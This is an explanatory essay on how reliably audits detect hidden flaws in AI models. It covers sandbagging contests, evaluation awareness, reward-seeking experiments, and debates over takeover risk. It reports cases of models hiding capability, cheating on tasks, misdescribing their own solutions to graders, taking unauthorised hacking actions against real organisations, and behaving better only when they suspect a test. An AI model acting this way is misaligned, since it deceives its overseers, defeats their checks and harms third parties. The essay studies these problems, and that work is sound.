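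The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of its investigations when it could only converse with the models. The most helpful tool, which used another model to write many varied passages for the tested model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. The average success rate across all the tools was 22.2% on the hardest group of models to audit.

Some flaws were much easier to find than others. With conversation alone, the auditor identified an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 investigations. But it identified one model's scepticism of AI regulation in only one of 16. This makes it risky to rely on repeated audits. If every investigation had an independent 35.5% chance of success, ten of them would find a flaw about 99% of the time. Ten investigations of the model sceptical of AI regulation would find its flaw only about 48% of the time.

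Extra evidence didn't always help either. Sheshadri and colleagues gave the auditor summaries of conversations produced by Petri, an automated auditing program, and its success rate fell to 30.9%. The summarized scenarios were largely about high-stakes sabotage, and the auditor spent much of its time following up on them. The summaries also directly described one model growing more excitable as a conversation went on, but the auditor mistook this for flattery.

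#### Auditors who failed

In another exercise, the auditors did worse than chance. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest run by researchers from AISI, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI. A model sandbags when it hides how capable it is, so testers might underestimate how much harm it could do. One team trained five models. Two sandbagged on tests of ability, and three performed normally but had odd habits, such as switching languages.

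A second team spent up to 160 person-hours trying to identify the sandbaggers and classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three harmless models. The organisers then gave them another 80 person-hours and let them train the models further, and they got two of the five right.

Further training was still the most useful method. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored a sandbagging model's full performance on that test. But the same training sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. A developer may therefore be able to remove this kind of flaw without knowing which models have it.

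Taylor and colleagues say their exercise was too small to estimate a detection rate, because it involved one team of auditors and ten models, including five from a practice round. The exercise does show that auditors can raise so many false alarms that their accusations mean little.

### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose a company thinks there is a 0.3 probability that its new model has a serious hidden flaw. It audits the model and finds nothing. If its auditors never raise false alarms, the formula for a failed search gives these results:

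| Detection probability | Where the figure comes from | Probability of a flaw after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | three of four human teams, 2025 | 0.10 |
| 0.58 | AuditBench, most helpful tool | 0.15 |
| 0.36 | AuditBench, conversation only | 0.22 |
| 0.22 | AuditBench, hardest models | 0.25 |
| 0.10 | a weak audit, for comparison | 0.28 |

A clean audit cuts the company's estimated probability of a serious problem by about two thirds if d is 0.75, but barely changes it if d is 0.1. The report would be the same in both cases, so someone who reads only that the auditors found no serious problem can't tell which estimate to believe.

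The company's starting probability matters too, and it can rest on evidence other than audits. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about. The argument relies partly on alignment tests, but also on Anthropic's experience with earlier models and on how it trained the current ones. Someone who finds this other evidence convincing might start at 0.05 instead of 0.3. A clean audit with a d of 0.36 would then lower the probability only to about 0.03.

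### Planted flaws and natural ones

Nobody can measure d directly for flaws that arise by accident during training, because nobody has a complete list of them. Researchers have to measure it on planted flaws instead, which may be easier or harder to find than accidental ones.

There are several reasons to think deliberately trained flaws are easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model to have one specific behaviour changes a small, recognisable part of its internal workings, whereas a natural flaw may be spread more widely. Their auditor also knew that each model had something to find and could make ten guesses about what it was. A company's auditors don't know whether their model has a serious flaw, so they may stop looking too soon or dismiss the one odd conversation that mattered.

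But planted flaws can also be harder to find, because someone may have hidden them on purpose. The team that trained the sandbagging models was trying to fool the auditors. Taylor and colleagues think sandbagging that arises by accident may be easier to detect, but that it could be harder if the model adapts to the auditors' attempts to expose it.

The number of natural flaws that auditors have found doesn't show that d is high, because it doesn't show what share of all flaws they find. Any flaw that models hid better would be missing from the record. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic argues that the flaws found so far were the easy ones. The models wrote out their bad reasoning where people could read it, and testers could bring out the behaviour with made-up scenarios.

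#### Flaws that came out by accident

One natural flaw came to light in July 2026, while AISI was testing how well Mythos 5 could hack. AISI had asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and had deliberately given it internet access. In nine of 43 attempts, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). At that rate, testers who stopped after five attempts would have had about a 31% chance of seeing no such actions.

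Anthropic had recently searched its own records for similar events by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. In July it reported three cases in which Claude had gained access to other organisations' systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the scan had left out a set of transcripts that contained a fourth case.

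Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four cases again, but no others as serious. In capture-recapture, complete overlap between two independent searches suggests that few or no cases remain. The overlap is weaker evidence here because Anthropic already knew about all four cases by the time of the second search, and both searches looked for tests in which the model had reached the internet. Neither search is good evidence about misbehaviour that doesn't involve the internet.

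### Models that know about the test

An AI model might behave well only when it recognises that someone is testing it, like a driver who keeps a clean record by slowing down whenever he sees a police car. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. It could make d fall as models improve, because more capable models are better at noticing that a scenario is artificial.

Models now very often notice that they might be in a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports on a test in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

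A model may wonder whether a situation is a test and then do what it would have done anyway, as Anthropic asks Claude to do, so the model didn't necessarily behave differently in 96% of cases. The effect on d depends on how much the model's suspicion changes its behaviour.

Suppose a model has a serious flaw that normally shows up in 2% of test scenarios, and auditors run 100 of them. The model classifies 96 of the 100 as likely tests.

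| Effect of the model's suspicion | Detection probability | Probability of a flaw after a clean audit, starting from 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.87 | 0.05 |
| misbehaves half as often | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| never misbehaves | 0.08 | 0.28 |

The 96% figure is the same in every row. If suspicion doesn't change the model's behavior, this audit is better than any in the earlier table. If the model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, the audit is nearly worthless, because only four of the 100 scenarios can reveal misbehavior.

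#### Evidence that the effect was small

Leike thinks that evaluation awareness played a fairly minor role in the progress of 2025. His main evidence is from Opus 4.5. While developing it, Anthropic found and removed a set of training data that was causing much of the model's evaluation awareness. If the model had been behaving well only because it recognised the tests, it should have behaved worse once it recognised fewer of them. Instead, the finished model was much less aware of being tested and much less misaligned. Anthropic also estimated the effect by examining the model's internal workings.

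This is good evidence because Anthropic changed the awareness directly and looked at what happened to the behaviour. It would be stronger if nothing else about the model had changed. Leike says he can't speak for other companies' models, and his evidence also can't show what is true of models released a year later.

#### Evidence that it has grown

Some results were already less reassuring. Schoen and Nitishinskaya, of Apollo Research, a testing organisation, and OpenAI, write that evaluation awareness has influenced alignment test results, and cite work on Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's o3.

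Anthropic's newest audit figures, from November 2026, cover models' awareness of being tested. Investigators used tools that read the model's internal state, and a judge model scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the model had treated the situation as a test and this had shaped a real choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

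These figures are more worrying than the 96%, because they concern awareness that affected what the model did. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the size or direction of the change in behaviour. Awareness might have led the model not to cheat, or only to mention that the situation looked like a test.

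*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured the change directly in a small experiment the same month. Models had a task that they could complete by taking a forbidden shortcut. In some runs, the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring how AI agents behave. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut 34% of the time without the line and 7% with it. The line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut 57% of the time without it and 53% with it.

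peralice calls the work very tentative. It took a couple of days and used one task, chosen because it seemed likely to show an effect. But if the result holds more widely, an audit that Fable 5.2 recognised as a test would reveal only about a fifth of this kind of cheating, while the same audit of Fable 5.1 would have revealed nearly all of it. Developers who compared the two scores would then overestimate how much the model had improved.

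In the same post, peralice describes nearly being misled by a clean result. On a larger set of tasks, Fable 5.2 hardly ever seemed to cheat, and when the grading software flagged it for cheating, the model's own account made the flags look like errors. A closer look showed that the model had misdescribed its solutions.

#### When a model thinks nothing is real

Awareness can also make a model behave worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated AISI's hacking test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. The attacks can't all be excused on the grounds that the model thought nobody real would be hurt, because it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.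 The investigators found similar results in other companies' models. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model thinks it is in a simulation.

Good behaviour in a test is harder to interpret. According to XenoSpectrum, AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better in the hacking test because their training had improved or because they were more aware of being tested. Auditors can't always rely on closer monitoring instead, because many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

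### Making tests more like real use

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to provoke misbehaviour. It also explains where each falls short. The fixed tests and the audits may share a weakness, because a model that recognises artificial scenarios could pass both.

Testers can make it harder for a model to recognise a test by starting from real conversations. In deployment simulation, OpenAI has a new model continue the beginnings of conversations that users have had with its models. OpenAI finds that this seems to reduce evaluation awareness significantly. But the method covers only problems that occur above a certain frequency in current use. If testers replay 100,000 conversations and see no serious misbehaviour, the rule of three puts its rate below about three in 100,000. A service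 that handles 100 million conversations a day could still have up to 3,000 serious failures daily. The test would also provide almost no evidence about situations that current users never create, such as a company putting the model in charge of all its computers.

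## Claims that alignment has no hard problem left

Some researchers have concluded from several years of mostly reassuring tests that existing methods will be enough to align AI far more capable than today's. Others accept the results but still expect a hard problem.

### How much the optimists claim

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had worked at the safety organisations FAR.AI and Redwood Research, made the boldest claim in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* (Garriga-Alonso, 2025). He wrote that intent alignment "is basically happening", meaning that models increasingly try to do what their developers want. He wasn't fully convinced, but thought existing tools would probably be enough. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, he quit his job that December because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work.

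Garriga-Alonso's main evidence was that models had mostly become better at following their developers' intentions while developers used more and more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success. He thought that models that behaved dishonestly in tests had usually been guessing what people wanted. In one experiment, a model acting as a stock trader under pressure to make money received an illegal tip and bought the shares, but it almost never did this when its instructions strongly discouraged such behaviour. Cundy and Gleave had also cut a model's rate of lying from 25% to 5% by training it against a lie detector that read its internal activity. Finally, models wrote out their reasoning and weren't yet good at hiding things in it, and nobody had seen one planning to take over the world.

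Readers disputed the claim about honesty. One had asked ChatGPT for quotations from a scanned document it couldn't read, and ChatGPT had made them up. Another pointed out that Claude Opus 4.5 cheated on 35% of impossible programming tasks even when asked to report that they were impossible. Garriga-Alonso said the invented quotations had changed his mind slightly.

David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has also become much more optimistic. In January 2026 he cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if nobody makes further progress on alignment. He still calls that risk unacceptable.

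Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, explains his reasoning in *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions* (Vals and davidad). When the program AlphaGo beat a Go champion in 2016, he concluded that a machine could become a brilliant strategist without learning anything about right and wrong. But language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including writing about how to behave. Dalrymple thinks this gives them a good grasp of what goodness is. If such models help train their successors, he expects the successors to become better.

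Dalrymple's evidence is harder to check than Garriga-Alonso's. He notes that OpenAI's o3, whose training relied heavily on problems with checkable answers, was less well aligned than Opus 4.5, which learned more from the feedback of other models. But a different company trained Opus 4.5 and released it seven months later, so the difference could have many other causes. In *Dialogue*, a conversation with Gabriel Alfour, Dalrymple said that talking to language models had restored his confidence. He accepted that they still often try to deceive their users, and that existing tests are poor measures of the quality he has in mind. He thought people with over a thousand hours' experience with them could get a good sense of a new model in about two hours. Nobody has measured how often a model with a hidden flaw would fool these people. The auditors who looked for sandbagging models spent far longer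 and did worse than chance.

Jan Leike claims less in *Alignment is not solved*, published in January 2026. Early in 2025, he was so nervous about new models that lied and cheated that he wrote a memo about them inside Anthropic. By the end of the year he thought the memo had aged badly, because simple changes to training had fixed much of this behaviour, and alignment increasingly looked solvable. But he wrote that developers were still working "on easy mode", because people could read and understand what a model had done. Nobody knows how to oversee models whose work people can't follow, which Leike calls the hard problem of alignment. His team spent much of 2025 on the related problem of supervising tasks that have no clear right answer, and made little progress.

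Leike hopes that people won't have to solve the hard problem themselves. In his view, they need only build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. They should be able to check its work because alignment research is their own field. He argues that if people could eventually have worked out how to align superintelligence, the model could too.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak rejects the idea that current alignment is good enough for AI to take over from here. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Barak, 2026), he agrees that models have become better aligned as they have become more capable. But he thinks the stakes have risen faster, because people give more capable models more important work. Models still cheat and lie, and attackers can still get around their safeguards. He expects the remaining problems to take many rounds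 of experiments to solve, during which companies will keep using imperfect models for riskier jobs.

### Why Hubinger still expects difficulty

Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests its alignment work, agrees with much of this. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he writes that current models are pretty well aligned. But he worries that developers have not yet reached the conditions in which he expects alignment to be hard.

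Hubinger uses a scale of difficulty drawn by Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic. The steam engine, which inventors improved largely by trial and error, is at the easy end. The Apollo programme, which needed a huge, organised effort, is further along. P versus NP, a question in theoretical computer science on which decades of work had brought little progress, is near the hard end. Hubinger thinks alignment is a steam-engine problem if developers only have to train away misbehaviour they can easily see, and he expects them to succeed in that case. But he thinks it could well be as hard as Apollo, and that the results so far do little to rule this out.

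*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, a March 2026 essay, tries to place alignment on the scale by comparing person-years of effort. It concludes that alignment is harder than the steam engine and probably easier than Apollo, and guesses that researchers have done 10% to 20% of the work.

Hubinger divides alignment into two problems. The first is how to oversee a system that is smarter than its overseers, which is close to Leike's hard problem. In November 2025 Hubinger thought nobody had faced it yet, because people could still understand what models were doing. Barak partly disagrees. He thinks developers have arguably passed the point where humans can supervise reliably at the scale needed, yet alignment has kept improving because models can monitor one another. If so, developers have already coped with part of the difficulty. But Barak may be describing more work than people can check,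 whereas Hubinger fears work that people couldn't understand however long they spent on it.

The second problem is ensuring that a model behaves well for the right reasons, so that it keeps doing so where nobody can check. In a talk in early 2024, Hubinger described three ways this could go badly wrong and gave a probability of catastrophe for each.

| Threat | Early 2024 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
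| Learning to predict text produces a model with harmful goals of its own | 5–10% | 1–5% |
| Reinforcement learning brings out a harmful character that the model learned from text | 10–15% | no new figure; only easy cases so far |
| Reinforcement learning on long real-world tasks produces a power-seeking agent | 20–25% | no new figure; hardly tested |

Developers have tested the first threat thoroughly by training much larger models on text, and it has not appeared. Hubinger never expected most of the trouble to come from that threat.

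The second threat has appeared, for example in models that resorted to blackmail. Hubinger thinks these models behaved rather like villains in fiction about AI, which made them easy to catch. A more capable model could instead imitate its best guess at how a real superintelligence would behave, and might hide its aims much better. Garriga-Alonso replied that the training data contains no superintelligences, so it would take a lot of training to bring out such a character, and the character would probably just say clever-sounding things.

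Hubinger worries most about the third threat. Companies have good commercial reasons to train models for long tasks, such as running a business for years. A model that gathers money and influence will do better at such tasks, so the training may produce an agent with long-term goals of its own. The agent would then have a reason to behave well during training so that its developers don't change those goals, and if it did, rewarding good results would no longer correct them. Garriga-Alonso doubts that models which begin by learning from people would turn into such agents, especially if developers teach them early on to accept correction. He adds that developers can read a model's reasoning and examine its internal activity as well as look at its results.

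If the three threats are independent, which Hubinger doesn't say, the midpoints of the 2024 ranges give a 37% chance that at least one leads to catastrophe. Lowering the first threat's probability to 3% reduces the total only to 34%.

### What would count against Hubinger

Someone could answer "we have not reached the hard part yet" forever. Hubinger's version is better because he named particular threats, put numbers on them, and lowered one of those numbers after the threat failed to appear.

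The third threat is harder to test, because behaviour alone can't settle the matter. If a company trains a model on years of simulated business and the model behaves perfectly, that fits Garriga-Alonso's prediction, but we would expect the same from an agent that hides its goals. Hubinger wants researchers to train small models in ways that are likely to produce the problem, and to use tools that examine a model's internal workings. If those tools reliably found hidden goals that researchers had planted, but found none in models trained on long tasks, he would have good reason to lower his 20–25% estimate. It would help if he also said in advance how much trouble-free training of this kind it would take for him to lower it.

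Garriga-Alonso thinks there is already more evidence against the pessimists than Hubinger allows. He says that before 2020 the pessimists expected very capable AI to pursue its goals ruthlessly. Today's models are very capable and mostly behave like people, so he concludes that everyone should trust the pessimists' theory less.

The two arguments are compatible. Suppose someone assigns a probability of 0.3 to serious misalignment that appears in models as capable as today's, 0.3 to misalignment that begins only later, and 0.4 to neither. Suppose they also think today's models would seem this well behaved only a tenth of the time in the first case, but always in the other two. After seeing the models behave well, they should lower the first probability to 0.04 and raise the others to 0.41 and 0.55. The total probability of misalignment falls from 0.6 to 0.45, as Garriga-Alonso says it should.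 But almost all of the remaining risk is of misalignment that hasn't had a chance to appear, which has become more likely, rising from 0.3 to 0.41. How much someone should change their mind depends on which kind of misalignment they expected.

### Whether developers get a second chance

Garriga-Alonso's deeper reason for optimism is that developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from each failure, as engineers do when a bridge collapses. In July 2025, for example, xAI's chatbot Grok began calling itself MechaHitler, and developers learned something about what to avoid. He thinks no single new model will be able to seize power, because models are expensive to train and improve gradually.

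Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, thinks trial and error stops working when it matters most. Developers can't tell from a model too weak to kill them whether their method would work on one that could. Abram Demski trusted trial and error in general but made an exception for safety, for much the same reason.

Suppose developers build ten generations of AI, each with a 20% chance of a serious failure. If one failure in a hundred is beyond recovery, the chance of at least one such failure is about 2%. If one in ten is, the chance is 18%. Suppose instead that the first seven generations can fail safely but any failure in the last three would be final. The chance of disaster is then 49%. If developers learn enough from the first seven to cut the risk for each of the last three from 20% to 2%, it falls to 6%. So the number of early failures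 matters less than whether their lessons still apply to the later models.

*Aligning AGI on the first critical try is plausible* argues that researchers could succeed on that try because they will already have tried their methods when less was at stake. It compares this to engineering, where people can trust a bridge without first building the same one a hundred times. The point about bridges is fair because engineers understand how load affects them, but alignment researchers have no comparable theory of how a model's goals change as it becomes more capable.

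Hubinger gives a different reason why developers might get only one chance. He agrees that a new model probably won't be able to take over the world by itself. But companies will use it to help design the next one, and a misaligned model could secretly align its successor to its own goals. Developers wouldn't learn from this failure because they wouldn't notice it. Anthropic's alignment researchers described a similar danger in 2025, in which people trust a misaligned model and it sabotages their work.

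Garriga-Alonso expects each model to be only slightly more capable than the one before, so that a trusted model can help people check its successor. He cites an experiment in which people with an AI assistant managed to supervise a stronger model. They may have succeeded because people and models were good at different things. If so, people would have less to contribute to checking a model that was better at everything. Hubinger thinks the gap between successive models is growing, because capabilities are improving exponentially. Whether the gap is growing depends on the measure. The length of task that models can complete has been doubling, but ratings based on how often one model beats another have risen at a fairly steady rate. Neither measures how hard it is for one model to catch another cheating.

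### Searching for a story in which a method fails

Paul Christiano, who led alignment work at OpenAI and helped invent the method of training models on human judgements, describes in *My research methodology* (2021) how he looks for problems with an alignment method before anyone builds the AI. He thinks of a method, then tries to think of a plausible story in which it produces an AI that deliberately deceives people and resists correction. If he finds such a story, he changes the method or looks for a different one. The story doesn't have to be likely, because he wants a method that would work even in the worst case.

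His first example is an AI that predicts what cameras will show after each possible plan and picks the plan whose video looks best to human judges. In the story, the AI understands the world better than the judges do. It finds a plan that secretly takes control of the cameras and shows the judges fake footage that looks good to them.

Christiano then gives the judges AI assistants to point out what they have missed. But the AI might know things about events off camera that the assistants can't extract, so he changes the method again, requiring the AI to use a model of the world that people can understand. In his next story, the AI simulates the world atom by atom. This is impossible because the simulation would have to include the computer running it, but Christiano could still repair the story by making the simulation less detailed.

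In 2021 he put the chance of finding a method with no plausible failure story at 25–50%. If he found one, he would describe it in more detail, since details make flaws easier to see, and then build and test it. At best, he expected convincing arguments and several years of failed attempts to think of a failure story, rather than a proof of safety. Even then, experiments could reveal a problem nobody had imagined.

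Because Christiano accepts far-fetched stories, he will reject many methods that would have worked. Suppose he finds a story for 99% of the methods that would fail and 80% of those that wouldn't. If a method starts with a 50% chance of failing, finding a story raises that chance only to 55%, but finding none lowers it to 5%. If he finds a story for only 90% of the bad methods, finding none lowers the chance only to 33%. So a method's survival is very reassuring only if the searchers hardly ever miss a real flaw, and nobody knows how often they do. Several years of failed searches by the same few people also provide less evidence than one might expect from the number of years.

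The optimists' observation that nothing has gone badly wrong so far is not a search of this kind, because it doesn't examine a particular method for aligning superhuman AI. Leike's plan to hand alignment research over to models comes closest to offering one, and a reader described a way it could fail. Science corrects itself partly because different researchers make different mistakes. If copies of one model do most of the research, they may all make the same mistake, and the people checking them may not see it. Leike suggests asking models to replicate important results many times, but this would not help if every copy shared the error.

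### New evidence in 2026

In July 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues) reported direct evidence about why some models behave well. During reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores a model's answers. The model might learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it thinks the grader will reward. The paper calls the second kind of model a reward-seeker. The two kinds behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so an ordinary test can't tell them apart.

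The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated them by training two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents to change what each copy believed. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI leaders who prefer honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to be honest and breaking it to finish a task.

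| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

By late in training, the model's honesty depended mostly on what it predicted the grader would reward. In a separate test, training another model to cheat for higher scores increased its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

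This counts against Garriga-Alonso's view that more reinforcement learning makes models better at following their developers' intentions. But the versions of o3 in the experiment had received no safety training, and the trend was stronger on some tasks than on others. Safety training might remove the tendency, or it might only teach a model what graders reward in safety tests. Højmark and colleagues worry about the second possibility, because a competent reward-seeker can score as well as an aligned model. Their experiment can also help auditors find a flaw that ordinary tests miss. It didn't test Hubinger's third threat, because seeking a grader's approval differs from seeking power over many years.

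Other evidence from 2026 is mixed. In *Alignment will happen by default*, Garriga-Alonso wrote that each new release seemed to cheat less. Claude Mythos 5 later attacked real organisations during a hacking test, although newer models behaved better. *Have we already lost?* (2026) gives reasons for optimism, including that improvised, hands-on alignment methods have worked for longer than some people expected and that many test results still seem to carry over to real use.

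#### Christiano's warning

*Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that Christiano opened his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by saying that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he meant that AI systems with their own goals would be in charge, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as powerless as an ordinary person trying to stop the US military.

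A few days later, in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and the chance of superintelligence in that year at about a third if developers don't slow down. He thought no single current approach had more than a 50% chance of letting people control superintelligence. He had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking as a private citizen. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wants AI companies to immediately stop working on better algorithms.

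If takeover requires superintelligence, Christiano's two figures imply about a 30% chance of takeover once superintelligence exists. This is close to the total from Hubinger's three threats, although the two men were estimating slightly different things. The main difference is that Christiano thinks superintelligence could arrive within a year.

### Questions to ask about such a claim

A researcher who hears that alignment has no hard problem left, or that disaster is likely, can ask six questions:

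1. Who has looked for the problem, or for the solution?
2. How often do such searches succeed when there is something to find?
3. What range of capability did they cover?
4. Who would have reported a discovery?
5. Has anyone demonstrated the thing directly?
6. What would a mistake cost?

The table applies them to two of the claims.

| | Garriga-Alonso: existing tools will probably be enough | Christiano: about a 10% risk of takeover within a year |
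|---|---|---|
| Who searched | researchers looking for flaws in models | researchers looking for ways to control superintelligence |
| Measured success | about a fifth to three quarters of planted flaws found | unknown |
| Range | models whose work people can mostly check | weaker models, because superintelligence doesn't exist yet |
| Who would report | outside researchers eagerly, companies perhaps less so | any company with a working method |
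| Demonstration | current models mostly behave well | models have sought reward and attacked real organisations, but none could take over |
| Cost of a mistake | possibly permanent loss of control | delayed benefits, and perhaps a lead for careless developers |

Garriga-Alonso's claim is weakest on range. He notes that people who work on a problem have an incentive to make it seem bigger. When safety researchers don't report a problem, that is therefore stronger evidence that it doesn't exist, but only if they could have seen it in the models they had.

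Christiano's claim also rests partly on a failed search. He argues that people may lose control of superintelligence because nobody has a reliable way to control it. A company that had such a method would want to announce it, so the lack of an announcement is good evidence that nobody has one now. It is much weaker evidence that nobody could find one, and researchers may have AI to help them look. But Christiano is talking about the next year, which leaves little time for a discovery. His forecast is also easier to doubt because it requires superintelligence to arrive very soon, and forecasts that put dates on AI progress have a poor record.

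How much the exact probability matters depends on how harmful a mistake would be. Suppose a takeover would be 100 times as bad as a year's pause in AI development, and a pause would halve the risk. If the risk is 10%, the pause prevents five times as much expected harm as it causes. If the risk is 1%, it causes twice as much harm as it prevents. By this calculation, even Dalrymple's 5–8% would justify a pause. But he doubts that a pause would reduce the risk at all. He thinks openly available models will soon be dangerous whatever the leading companies do, and that people will need well-aligned superintelligence to defend themselves.
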